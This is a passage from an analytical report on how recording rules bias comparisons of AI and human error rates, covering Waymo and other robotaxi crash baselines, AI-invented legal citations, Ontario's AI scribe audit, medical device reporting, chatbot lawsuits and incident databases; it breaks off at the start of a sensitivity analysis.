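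Part of the difficulty is that premiums depend heavily on a driver's past accidents and traffic offences, which have no direct equivalent for software, as Odom (2025) explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, a NAMIC analysis. The trade bodies also have a commercial reason to call the evidence inadequate, because they are lobbying for access to vehicle data.

PYMNTS reports that Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50 per cent less per mile when they use Full Self-Driving, which a human must supervise, and that Allianz Partners will insure Waymo's launches in London and Munich. But a discount is a business decision and doesn't show how many claims the insurer has received.

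Claims data on automated vehicles may stay scarce for years. *Carriers urged to match AV spending to adoption* (Cueto, 2026) reports a forecast by the consulting firm Milliman that highly and fully automated vehicles will make up less than 3 per cent of insured American vehicles by 2035. Safer cars also produce fewer claims to study. At Waymo's 2024 rate, a fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles to produce 100 injury claims.

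### Pricing from a short record

Actuaries have a standard method for short records, called credibility weighting. They combine a city's own rate with the average for all cities and give the city's rate more weight as its mileage grows:

**estimated rate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate**

Z is the credibility weight, between 0 and 1. Jang's pricing paper applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles.

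| City | Million miles | Own crash rate per million miles | Z | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's rate falls from 10.15 to 6.12 because the formula gives little weight to its 7 million miles. A city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of the estimate. These rates count SGO crashes, many of which nobody would file a claim for, and Jang warns that an insurer setting prices would have to use liability claims instead. The 2024 study had 11 liability claims across all four cities.

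For cities where Waymo had no usable record, Jang used data from places with similar streets, traffic and population. The estimate for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles, but its 95 per cent interval, from 0.14 to 8.28, is too wide to be much use for setting insurance prices.

The central estimate for Boston also looks too low, since San Francisco, the city most like Boston in the model, had 6.98. This is probably because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99 per cent of the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Including this effect would raise Boston's estimate to roughly 7. Each software release can change how the cars drive, so claims from an earlier version may be a poor guide to the current one, even in a city with a long record.

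## Which drivers, roads and miles belong in the human baseline?

Dividing even a complete count of crashes by the wrong miles would give a misleading human baseline. Police and insurers record crashes but not the miles driven without one, so researchers take mileage from other sources and choose which drivers and roads to include. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and Waymo made different choices for San Francisco, and their human injury-crash rates differ by a factor of more than three, even after allowing for unreported crashes.

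### Crashes and crashed vehicles

In 2022, American police reported 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

Scanlon and colleagues explain the difference between counting crashes and counting drivers who crash with an imaginary town of six drivers, who each drive 2,000 miles a year. In one year, two of them collide with each other and a third runs off the road. The town has had two crashes in 12,000 miles, or one every 6,000 miles. But three drivers have crashed, so the average driver crashes once every 4,000 miles.

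When a robotaxi collides with a private car, the fleet's rate counts one crashed vehicle and none of the private car's miles, as the 4,000-mile figure does. The human baseline therefore has to count every crashed vehicle too. Young (2021), a review of early studies, argued that the crashed-vehicle rate was the wrong one to use, but Scanlon and colleagues found no physical or mathematical reasoning behind the claim.

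Fatal crash rates also depend on whether they count people or vehicles. In 2021, 42,939 people died on American roads, or 1.37 per 100 million miles, while 61,332 vehicles were in fatal crashes, or 1.96 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's influential 2016 study of how far automated cars must drive to prove their safety used the death rate where it should have used the vehicle rate. Waymo points out another problem with counting injured people per mile. As a fleet grows, a larger share of its crashes involve two of its own cars. Such a crash adds about as many injured people to the total as any other, but the fleet's mileage includes both cars, so the rate falls even if each car crashes as often as before.

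Reporting miles per crash instead of crashes per mile can also mislead. Suppose one automated system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for people, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for people. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 per cent fewer.

### The dispute over Cummings's figures

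Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, has published some of the least favourable comparisons for robotaxis. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports her California results for December 2021 to November 2023. Human drivers had 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than interstates. Waymo had about 1,000, while Cruise and Zoox, another robotaxi company, had up to 3,000 and 4,000 respectively.

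Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, had already objected to a similar comparison in a 2024 paper by Cummings. They accepted that it had adjusted for road type, but said it counted crashes for human drivers and crashed vehicles for automated fleets, used national data for local fleets, and left out fatal crashes. Cummings's later human figure, 2.24 per million miles, also appears to count crashes rather than vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues' national data for roads other than interstates give about 2.3 crashes per million miles, or 4.1 crashed vehicles.

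Leaving out fatal crashes hardly matters, because they account for only about 0.4 per cent of the crashed vehicles in those data. The other choices matter much more:

| Human baseline | Crashes or crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo's rate of about 10, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings's average driver | 2.24 | 4.5 times as high |
| The same, converted to crashed vehicles | 4.0 | 2.5 times as high |
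| San Francisco County, police-reported | 5.9 | 1.7 times as high |
| San Francisco County, with NHTSA's correction for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 5 per cent lower |
| Cummings's rideshare drivers | About 14 | About 29 per cent lower |

San Francisco suits this check because Waymo did most of its California driverless driving there during those years. Correcting the units removes much of the apparent gap, but Waymo still looks worse than people until the baseline includes crashes that nobody reported. The table shows that the 4.5 doesn't measure how much worse Waymo drove. It doesn't show that Waymo was safer than people at the time, because the correction for unreported crashes is the weakest one for minor crashes.

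Cummings also compared Waymo with rideshare drivers, whom she called four to six times as dangerous as the average driver. She told Land Line that, with "a huge benefit of the doubt", Waymo was at best on a par with them. Her multiple may be too high. If the rideshare figure counts the companies' crashed cars against their own miles, it has the same mismatch with the human average as the robotaxi figures.

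She also considered the crash rates too uncertain to be scientifically valid, and then studied what caused the crashes. In nearly half of the more than 200 crashes she examined, another vehicle had struck the robotaxi from behind, about twice the share for human drivers. She attributed many of these to "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for an object that isn't there.

Rear-end crashes can double as a share of all crashes without becoming more frequent per mile. In Waymo's latest data, front-to-rear collisions make up about 48 per cent of its cars' injury crashes, compared with about 17 per cent of those expected of human drivers. Yet Waymo had 48 per cent fewer of these collisions than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Their share is higher because other kinds of injury crash fell much further. Phantom braking could still be a fault, and without it Waymo's rate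 of front-to-rear collisions might be even lower.

### Which streets people drove on

The same human driver crashes more often on some streets than on others. Scanlon and colleagues found that passenger vehicles in San Francisco County crashed 33 per cent more often per mile on surface streets than on all roads in the county. The difference was 10 per cent in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. At the time of these studies, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, so a baseline that included freeways would have made human drivers look too safe.

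Location within a city also matters. If people in a city have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is 3.5. A robotaxi company that does three-quarters of its driving downtown, and whose cars crash as often as people do in each place, would have a rate of 6.5. Compared with the city average, its cars would look 86 per cent more dangerous than human drivers.

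Waymo corrects for this with a method by Chen and colleagues, which weights the human rate in each small area by the share of the robotaxis' miles driven there:

**weighted human rate = sum over areas of (share of robotaxi miles × human crash rate)**

In the imaginary city, that gives 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2, or 6.5, which is the right comparison.

Weighting by area may not explain why Waymo's human baselines are higher than those of Teoh and colleagues at IIHS. The table compares the two sets of injury-crash rates per million miles. The third column shows the IIHS rate divided by 0.68 to apply Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. The fourth shows Scanlon and colleagues' county rates for 2022, which include that correction but are not weighted by area.

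| City | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | County in 2022, corrected | Waymo's current baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 5.82 | 6.71 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | – | 3.25 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, correcting for unreported crashes almost eliminates the gap between the IIHS rates and Waymo's baseline. The close match is partly luck, because the IIHS rates start 7 to 12 per cent above the county rates and Waymo's weighting seems to raise its baseline by a similar amount. After the correction, Waymo's baseline is still about 1.6 times the IIHS rate in Austin and about 3.6 times in San Francisco.

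The county column shows that weighting explains little of the San Francisco gap. Moving from the county rate to Waymo's current baseline adds only about 15 per cent, and some of that may come from newer data. The remaining factor of about 3.1 existed before weighting.

Most of the difference probably comes from the area chosen. Teoh and colleagues used the San Francisco urbanized area, which includes Oakland, whereas Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco County. In 2022 the wider area had 11,511 vehicles in injury crashes over 8.2 billion miles. Scanlon and colleagues counted 3,426 in the county over 0.86 billion miles. If the two counts were fully comparable, the county would have had 30 per cent of the vehicles in injury crashes on 10 per cent of the miles, and the rest of the area would have had 1.1 such vehicles per million miles.

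The two crash rates aren't fully comparable. Scanlon and colleagues counted only passenger vehicles and left out every state highway in California, including some slower stretches, while Teoh and colleagues left out only interstates and freeways. But the county's rate is higher even with all its roads included, freeways among them: 4.4 crashed passenger vehicles per million miles in police reports, against 2.5 for IIHS's wider area without freeways.

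Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as a reasonable comparison because people drive throughout it, and because urbanized areas have standard boundaries and published mileage, which make the calculation easier to repeat. But the county is the better choice for comparing a robotaxi with the people who drive on the same streets. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate in San Francisco is about 73 per cent lower than the county's police-reported rate of 5.9, whereas IIHS found a 35 per cent difference using the wider area.

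Combining cities can introduce a similar error. The overall IIHS human rate of 4.06 weights each city by its human traffic, so Los Angeles counts for 41 per cent of it, although only 10 per cent of Waymo's miles were there. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead lowers the human rate to about 3.8, but makes little difference to the comparison here, reducing Waymo's advantage from 68 to 67 per cent.

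Mileage estimates can also shift for no obvious reason. In Phoenix, the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported crashes fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, but the human crash rate rose by 22 per cent because the official mileage estimate dropped by 18 per cent. In San Francisco, estimated mileage rose by 29 per cent and the crash rate fell by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how states report, but their tests found that the shifts made no substantive difference to their conclusions.

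Even a baseline weighted by location doesn't account for time of day. Waymo reports that Chen and colleagues found generally higher crash rates late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so they can't show when people drove. In the IIHS study, darkness was a factor in 41 per cent of Waymo's police-reportable crashes and 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes, which may mean that robotaxis do more of their driving at night. If so, the human baseline is too low for the hours they drive, and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

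Speed could bias the comparison the other way. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. If robotaxis keep to slower streets within each area, their crashes would tend to cause fewer injuries regardless of how well they drive.

### Which human driver

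Robotaxis compete with taxis and ride-hail cars, which suggests using those drivers as the baseline. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) describes the institute's study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It argues that national data can't supply a suitable crash rate, because the crash files record the type of location but the mileage files don't.

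Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark* reports 64.9 crashes per million miles, based on 5.6 million miles of driving. That is more than four times the rideshare rate in Cummings's research and about six times the San Francisco County rate corrected for unreported crashes. Ride-hail drivers are unlikely to be that much worse than other local drivers. The study combined driving recordings with insurance information, and Scanlon and colleagues could not tell how minor a contact it counted as a crash.

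The choice between these baselines could have decided how dangerous Cruise's cars appeared. Land Line reports that they crashed 30 times per million miles. That is 54 per cent less often than the ride-hail drivers in the San Francisco study, who crashed 64.9 times per million miles, but 13 times as often as Cummings's average driver. Cruise published the ride-hail figure and had an obvious interest in a high human rate. A ride-hail baseline would be useful if it counted the same kinds of crash as the robotaxi figures, but Waymo says no public data cover ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crash severities.

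Most studies compare robotaxis with the average driver. That average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so some readers may think it sets too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues regard it as legitimate to compare robotaxis either with the average driver, which reflects how people actually drive, or with a sober, attentive driver, which reflects how they could drive.

In its own tests, Waymo compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a hypothetical attentive driver, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Calculating a crash rate for this driver is harder because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

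The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the missing mileage. Suppose, as an invented example, that drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers drove 40 per cent of the crashed vehicles behind the IIHS rate of 4.06. If they drove 10 per cent of the miles, everyone else's rate was 2.7, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 53 per cent lower. If they drove 25 per cent of the miles, everyone else's rate was 3.2, and Waymo's is 61 per cent lower. In the 10 per cent case, they would have to account for about 72 per cent of the crashed vehicles for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

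Removing drunk drivers from the baseline is also difficult. A sober driver hit by a drunk one has still crashed, so the sober driver's vehicle stays in the baseline. Excluding every crash that involved a drunk driver would remove some of sober drivers' crashes but none of their miles, making them look safer than they are.

Drivers of newer cars are another demanding baseline. When Swiss Re compared Waymo with them, Waymo's advantage in injury claims fell only from 92 to 90 per cent. This group still includes bad drivers. People who buy new cars may also differ from other drivers in age or income, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the car.

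The average local driver is the right starting point for a regulator deciding whether robotaxis will reduce crashes in a city, because robotaxis might replace local drivers' trips. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home needs a baseline of attentive drivers, which nobody has yet measured well.

### Cars with nobody inside

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt, but a robotaxi between fares is empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes involved an empty car. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 when the car was occupied.

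Jang measured how far this affects the apparent severity of crashes. The analysis covers several companies and compares the share of crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the automated car:

| Crashes | Number | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless, empty | 87 | 13.8% |
| Driverless, occupied | 80 | 43.8% |
| Driverless, all | 167 | 28.1% |
| Human-driven | 103,096 | 65.6% |

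The gap between human-driven and driverless crashes is 37.5 percentage points. Counting only occupied driverless cars narrows it to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Jang warns that this adjustment introduces its own bias, because a car carrying a passenger may take different routes, at different times and speeds, from one returning to its depot.

The 42 per cent applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to how often cars crash, so it should not be taken off Waymo's published reduction in injury crashes. A rough adjustment is to assume that empty cars' crashes would have injured someone as often as occupied cars' crashes did. That raises the number of injury crashes by 56 per cent on Jang's figures, and by 39 per cent on those of Teoh and colleagues if injuries of unknown severity are counted. Applied to Waymo's own data, these increases would leave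 its injury-crash rate 72 and 75 per cent below the human rate, respectively, instead of 82 per cent.

Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of the benefit but thinks they are unlikely to explain all of it. Its best evidence is that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and the airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

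Whether to adjust for empty miles depends on the question. The unadjusted rate is right for a city counting casualties per vehicle mile, since an injury that didn't happen because the car was empty is still one injury fewer. It is wrong as a measure of driving skill, and it overstates the safety of a passenger's trip because the empty miles driven to reach the passenger carry their own risk. If 40 per cent of Waymo's miles were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.1 per million occupied miles, about 70 per cent below the human rate of 3.77.

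Teoh and colleagues note that extra driving could cancel some of the benefit. Waymo says its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent to cause a net rise in crashes. That threshold is too low if its cars replace human driving, because at an 82 per cent lower injury-crash rate, a robotaxi would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. If the passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, the robotaxi replaces no human driving, and every mile it drives adds some risk.

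### Roads where people switch the automation on

Robotaxi companies decide where their cars drive, while owners of cars with driver assistance decide when to switch it on, so the mix of roads it is used on can be very different from that of ordinary driving. Scanlon and colleagues' national totals imply that human-driven passenger vehicles crash 1.3 times per million miles on interstates and 4.1 times on other roads. Interstates account for about a quarter of the miles, so the average across all roads is 3.4.

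Suppose a driver assistance system is no safer than people on either kind of road, but owners use it mostly on long trips, so 80 per cent of its miles are on interstates. It would have about 1.9 crashes per million miles and look 45 per cent safer than the average driver.

Tesla's cars accounted for 84 per cent of the more than 2,000 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA, according to Land Line. That share can't show that Tesla's system is dangerous without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Even a low crash rate per mile couldn't show that the system is safe unless the human rate used for comparison came from the same mix of roads.

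The carmaker's figures and the human baseline would also have to count the same kinds of crashes. Off the interstates, human drivers have about 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles but only 0.97 in which an airbag deploys. A carmaker that counted only its airbag crashes and compared them with all police-reported human crashes would appear 76 per cent safer even if its cars drove no differently from humans.

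The SGO covers any crash in which the automation was on within the previous 30 seconds, so it includes crashes just after the system switches off. A shorter window would miss some crashes in which the driver took over too late, and might add them to the human total. Because a person supervises the system throughout, a low crash rate would reflect both the driver and the software. The closest human baseline would be people driving similar new cars on the same roads with the system off.

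## What happens where AI errors and human errors are recorded by different rules?

Few companies outside driving have to report their AI systems' mistakes the way robotaxi operators do under the SGO. A mistake usually becomes public only if a judge, auditor, journalist or lawyer happens to find it. When people make mistakes in the same kind of work, a malpractice insurer may learn of them, or they may go unreported.

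Some forces raise the count of AI errors and others lower it. AI errors make news and people go looking for them, which raises the count. But most companies have no duty to report and can settle complaints privately, and many AI errors go down as mistakes by the person who should have checked the output. The balance differs between fields:

| Field | Who records the AI's errors | Who records people's errors | Which side tends to look worse |
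|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Judges who notice them, then volunteers who collect the rulings | Insurers, if a client makes a claim | AI |
| Clinical notes | Evaluators who test the software | Usually nobody | AI |
| Medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals, under federal rules | Researchers who recheck doctors' work | People |
| Chatbots | Users, families, lawyers and journalists | Usually nobody | AI |

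### Invented citations in court

Language models can invent the earlier cases that lawyers cite to support their arguments. Researchers call these inventions hallucinations. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known list of court rulings about them. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

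Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally lists a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes some exceptions. The list is not meant to cover all fake citations, so it leaves out lawyers who invent cases without AI and can't show whether AI invents cases more often than people do. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* points out that the list also covers false quotations, misrepresented cases and outdated law, mistakes lawyers also make without AI.

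Charlotin's list depends heavily on where people look. In mid-2026, 1,116 of its 1,600 cases (70 per cent) came from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. The high American share therefore doesn't show that American lawyers are unusually careless with AI.

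The number of rulings also hasn't tracked the models' error rate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number. The early GPT-3.5 models got about 25 per cent wrong, the best model of mid-2024 got 1.23 per cent wrong, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57 per cent wrong. Yet Charlotin's list has only about 70 rulings from before 2025, when the worst of these models were in use, and about 1,390 from 2026. More people now use AI for court papers, and more judges know to look for its mistakes.

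Even the recent trend is uncertain. Robert reports 462, 435 and 376 cases in the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, but some of it may reflect delays in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, a third more than were on the list at the end of December 2025, so more than 200 older cases must have been added since then. A 23 per cent increase in the third-quarter figure would be enough to match the first quarter's.

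Other lists use different rules. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) has 100 entries, including suspected and disputed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee's list covers a wider area and a longer period, so its looser rule explains only part of the difference.

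One of the Bureau's 25 cases may not involve an AI error. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot an interview transcript and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal condemned the officer's conduct, but Copilot may have done what the officer asked.

Lists can also attribute human errors to AI. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer could not explain the citations but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. AI may have produced the citations despite the lawyer's denial, but the ruling doesn't establish that.

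### How often lawyers err without AI

Fake citations predate language models. Liu and colleagues mention one from 2009 and describe such fabrications as rare. Honest mistakes can look like fabrication. CloudLex, a legal software company, describes a lawyer who blamed faulty citations on a working document, which mixed copied excerpts with paraphrased notes and ended up in the final brief.

Liu and colleagues also came across some ordinary mistakes by lawyers. To test software that checks citations, they took excerpts from 245 appellate briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The software missed some of the planted errors, but it also found more than ten typing mistakes by the original lawyers. If all of these were in the excerpts set aside for testing, which would contain roughly 1,300 citations, the lawyers had made a mistake in at least 0.8 per cent of those citations.

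That is close to the 1.23 per cent for the best ChatGPT model, but the two figures measure different things. A wrong volume number would count as a hallucination if it led to another case, but a wrong page number within the right case would not. Nobody searched the briefs systematically for lawyers' own mistakes, so the real share could be higher. The researchers had also chosen appellate briefs for their high quality. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the filings on Charlotin's list came from people representing themselves. Those people may make more mistakes than appellate lawyers even without AI.

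Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) notes that judges have long seen misquotations and misrepresented cases. But the legal writer Bryan Garner observes that lawyers often ignored advice to check their citations because mistakes had modest consequences, and that the current penalties are mostly for obvious inventions. A lawyer who stretches the meaning of a real case is therefore less likely to appear in any record than someone who files a case invented by a chatbot.

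Legal malpractice claims don't fill the gap. Kritzer and Vidmar (2024) found in *When the Lawyer Screws Up* that there was almost no empirical research on them, while the literature on medical claims was large. Levin (2019) notes in *When Lawyers Screw Up*, a review of an earlier book by the same researchers, that legal malpractice often goes undetected and that lawyers and clients sometimes settle the matter without telling the insurer.

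The American Bar Association publishes a profile of legal malpractice claims based on data from insurers. Bassingthwaighte's *How to Manage the Risks Associated with Substantive Malpractice Missteps* reports that 51 per cent of claims from 2020 to 2023 involved substantive errors, such as not knowing the law or missing a conflict of interest. More than 35 per cent arose from preparing, filing or sending documents. Like the 94 per cent figure for drivers, these are shares of known failures, so they don't give an error rate. LMICK, a Kentucky malpractice insurer, warned of the same problem in its own review, because claims statistics leave out how many lawyers work in each area and for how long.

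Oregon's data come closer to a rate because the state requires lawyers to carry malpractice insurance and records all claims. *13-2 Likelihood of Being Sued* reports that the annual claim rate was 8.7 per cent of lawyers in 1988 and later rose to 13.2 per cent. But one lawyer may file hundreds of citations a year, and a wrong one seldom costs a client enough to justify a claim. A law firm that compared its AI tool's citation errors with its lawyers' malpractice claims would conclude that the lawyers hardly ever erred.

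### Notes written by software

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 of them for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, sent every company the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals judged the resulting notes, and all 20 systems had made mistakes.

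| Mistake | Systems that made it |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 |
| Missed details of the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

These are percentages of systems, not of notes. If the 12 systems that recorded the wrong drug each did so in only one of their two notes, the mistake appeared in 30 per cent of notes, not 60 per cent. Every system was given the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could account for all 12 errors.

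The mental health results depend heavily on the counting rule. The share of systems that missed details is 85 per cent (17 of 20) if one failure is enough, and 30 per cent (six of 20) if a system had to fail both tests. The audit's summary chart gives only the 30 per cent figure. If the 17 include the six that failed both tests, the mistake appeared in 23 of the 40 notes, or about 58 per cent.

The test may also have been too easy on the software. The companies produced the notes on their own premises and sent them in. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditors point out that a company could have run a recording through its software several times or altered the result.

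Supply Ontario wanted to choose suppliers, so it didn't need doctors to write notes from the same recordings. Without such notes, nobody can tell whether the software made more mistakes than doctors would have. A doctor's ordinary notes are harder to check because there is usually no recording of the appointment. If a doctor forgets to write down a patient's anxiety, someone who reads the chart later will probably never know the patient brought it up.

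AI scribes could change the human baseline. If the software records symptoms that doctors used to leave out, researchers who review charts may find more missed diagnoses even though the doctors are no worse than before.

### Errors that go down as the supervisor's

Ontario tested the scribes' notes before any doctor had corrected them. The responsible minister responded to the audit by saying that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). A working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk if humans review the notes and purchasing is disciplined. Neither statement shows how many mistakes doctors catch, and the auditors found that doctors didn't have to confirm in the software that they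 had checked a note.

Once a doctor accepts an AI scribe's note, any remaining mistake looks like the doctor's. If the note lists the wrong drug and a patient is harmed, the patient will probably claim against the doctor or hospital, and an incident report may describe a prescribing error without mentioning the scribe. The AI's error then becomes part of the human error baseline. The same can happen in law, where a client harmed by a citation the AI invented would normally sue the lawyer who filed it. The Nebraska court stressed that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

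Comparing an AI scribe's raw notes with doctors' finished notes would make the software look worse than it is in use, while comparing malpractice claims against doctors with claims against scribe companies would make it look better. A company with one of the 20 approved systems could have no claims because doctors corrected every mistake, or because patients blamed the doctors for the mistakes the doctors missed.

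Reporting is generally not required, but medical devices are an exception. Some diagnostic programs, such as those that look for disease on scans, count as medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while reporting is voluntary for individual doctors.

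These rules work best when a device fails visibly, such as when a pump stops. A program that misses a tumour may appear to be working normally. If the radiologist misses it too, the cancer may be found a year later, when staff have little reason to recheck what the program marked on the old scan. Staff may also describe the event as the radiologist's mistake, or name the scanner in the report instead of its software.

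Suppose a program reads a million X-rays and makes an error on 40,000 of them, or 4 per cent, the upper estimate for radiologists in ordinary practice. If manufacturers and hospitals report 40 of those errors, the program appears to err once in 25,000 X-rays, one-thousandth of the radiologists' rate, although the two are equally accurate. The number of reports is invented, but the bias would be large at any plausible reporting rate if the count of radiologists' errors came from a systematic second reading and the count of the program's errors came from reports to the FDA.

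Device reports can also overstate a problem. A hospital and a manufacturer may both report the same event, and a report that a device *may* have contributed to a death doesn't establish that it did. As with hospital incident reports, a sudden rise in reports after a safety warning could reflect better reporting rather than more harm.

### What chatbot lawsuits can show

In 2025 and 2026, users and bereaved families sued chatbot companies over suicides and other serious harm. A complaint presents one side's allegations, which a court may never test if the parties settle. But it can include transcripts of what the chatbot wrote that can reveal a dangerous failure the company needs to fix.

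The number of lawsuits doesn't show how often chatbots harm people. Most people who come to harm after using a chatbot probably don't sue, and some would have come to harm without it. Suppose 50 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 similar people die by suicide each year. If the chatbot had no effect, about 5,000 users would still die by suicide each year. Twenty families might sue whether the chatbot raised the rate to 11 per 100,000, causing 500 more deaths, or lowered it to 9, preventing 500.

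The lawsuits also lack a human comparison. People in distress might otherwise talk to a friend, a therapist or a helpline volunteer, or to nobody. Friends also give harmful advice, but there is rarely a full transcript of it, and friends are seldom worth suing. Therapists can face malpractice claims, though these presumably miss most errors, as claims against other clinicians do. Lawsuits therefore make chatbots look worse than the people they might replace, but can't show which is more dangerous.

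### Counting incidents from the news

Several projects collect AI incidents of every kind, mostly from news coverage. Their counts depend on what journalists report and what the collectors regard as an incident. In May 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added the Ontario audit to its monitor as *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). The entry's AI-generated explanation refers to hallucinations "during testing and some actual use". But the mistakes the auditors described came from simulated recordings. Their example of harm in real use was a privacy breach involving a transcription tool the province had not approved.

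The volunteer-run AI Incident Database groups news reports about the same event, which avoids counting each article as a separate incident. One entry, with 45 reports, concerns a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account after an automatic system flagged violent conversations, but did not alert the police until after the attack. The company said the conversations had not shown a credible and imminent threat. The automatic flagging had worked, and the alleged failure was the company's decision not to alert the police earlier. An analyst who counted the entry as a ChatGPT error would therefore be misclassifying a company decision.

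The number of incidents also grows with use. Lin and colleagues point out that a model with more users may accumulate more failures without being any less reliable. In this invented example, a database includes every harm that reaches the press:

| Year | Users | Harms per million users | Total harms | Share reported in the press | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
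| 2 | 100 million | 0.5 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 3 | 200 million | 0.5 | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Between the first and second years, the number of recorded incidents rises tenfold while the risk to each user halves. In the third year, journalists lose interest, and the number of recorded incidents falls by half although twice as many people are harmed. A database like this can still alert companies and regulators to new kinds of failure, but it can't show whether AI has become safer.

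## How far can these biases be corrected?

Analysts can often work out whether unrecorded events would change the answer, even though no correction can recover the events themselves. The simplest method is to adjust the human error rate and see how much the answer changes. The most reliable is to measure how people perform with and without the AI under the same rules, instead of relying on the records. This costs far more and is still a poor way to detect rare disasters.

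### Varying the correction

Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82 per cent below the human rate if the human rate includes the usual correction for unreported crashes, and 74 per cent below it if not. The corrected human rate would have to be about 5.6 times too high for Waymo and human drivers to be equally safe, but removing the correction lowers the human rate by a factor of only 1.5.

A mistake in the correction therefore can't reverse the result on its own. Injury crashes would also have to be missing from Waymo's side. Recalculating a result under different assumptions is called sensitivity analysis, and here it can vary both capture rates at once:

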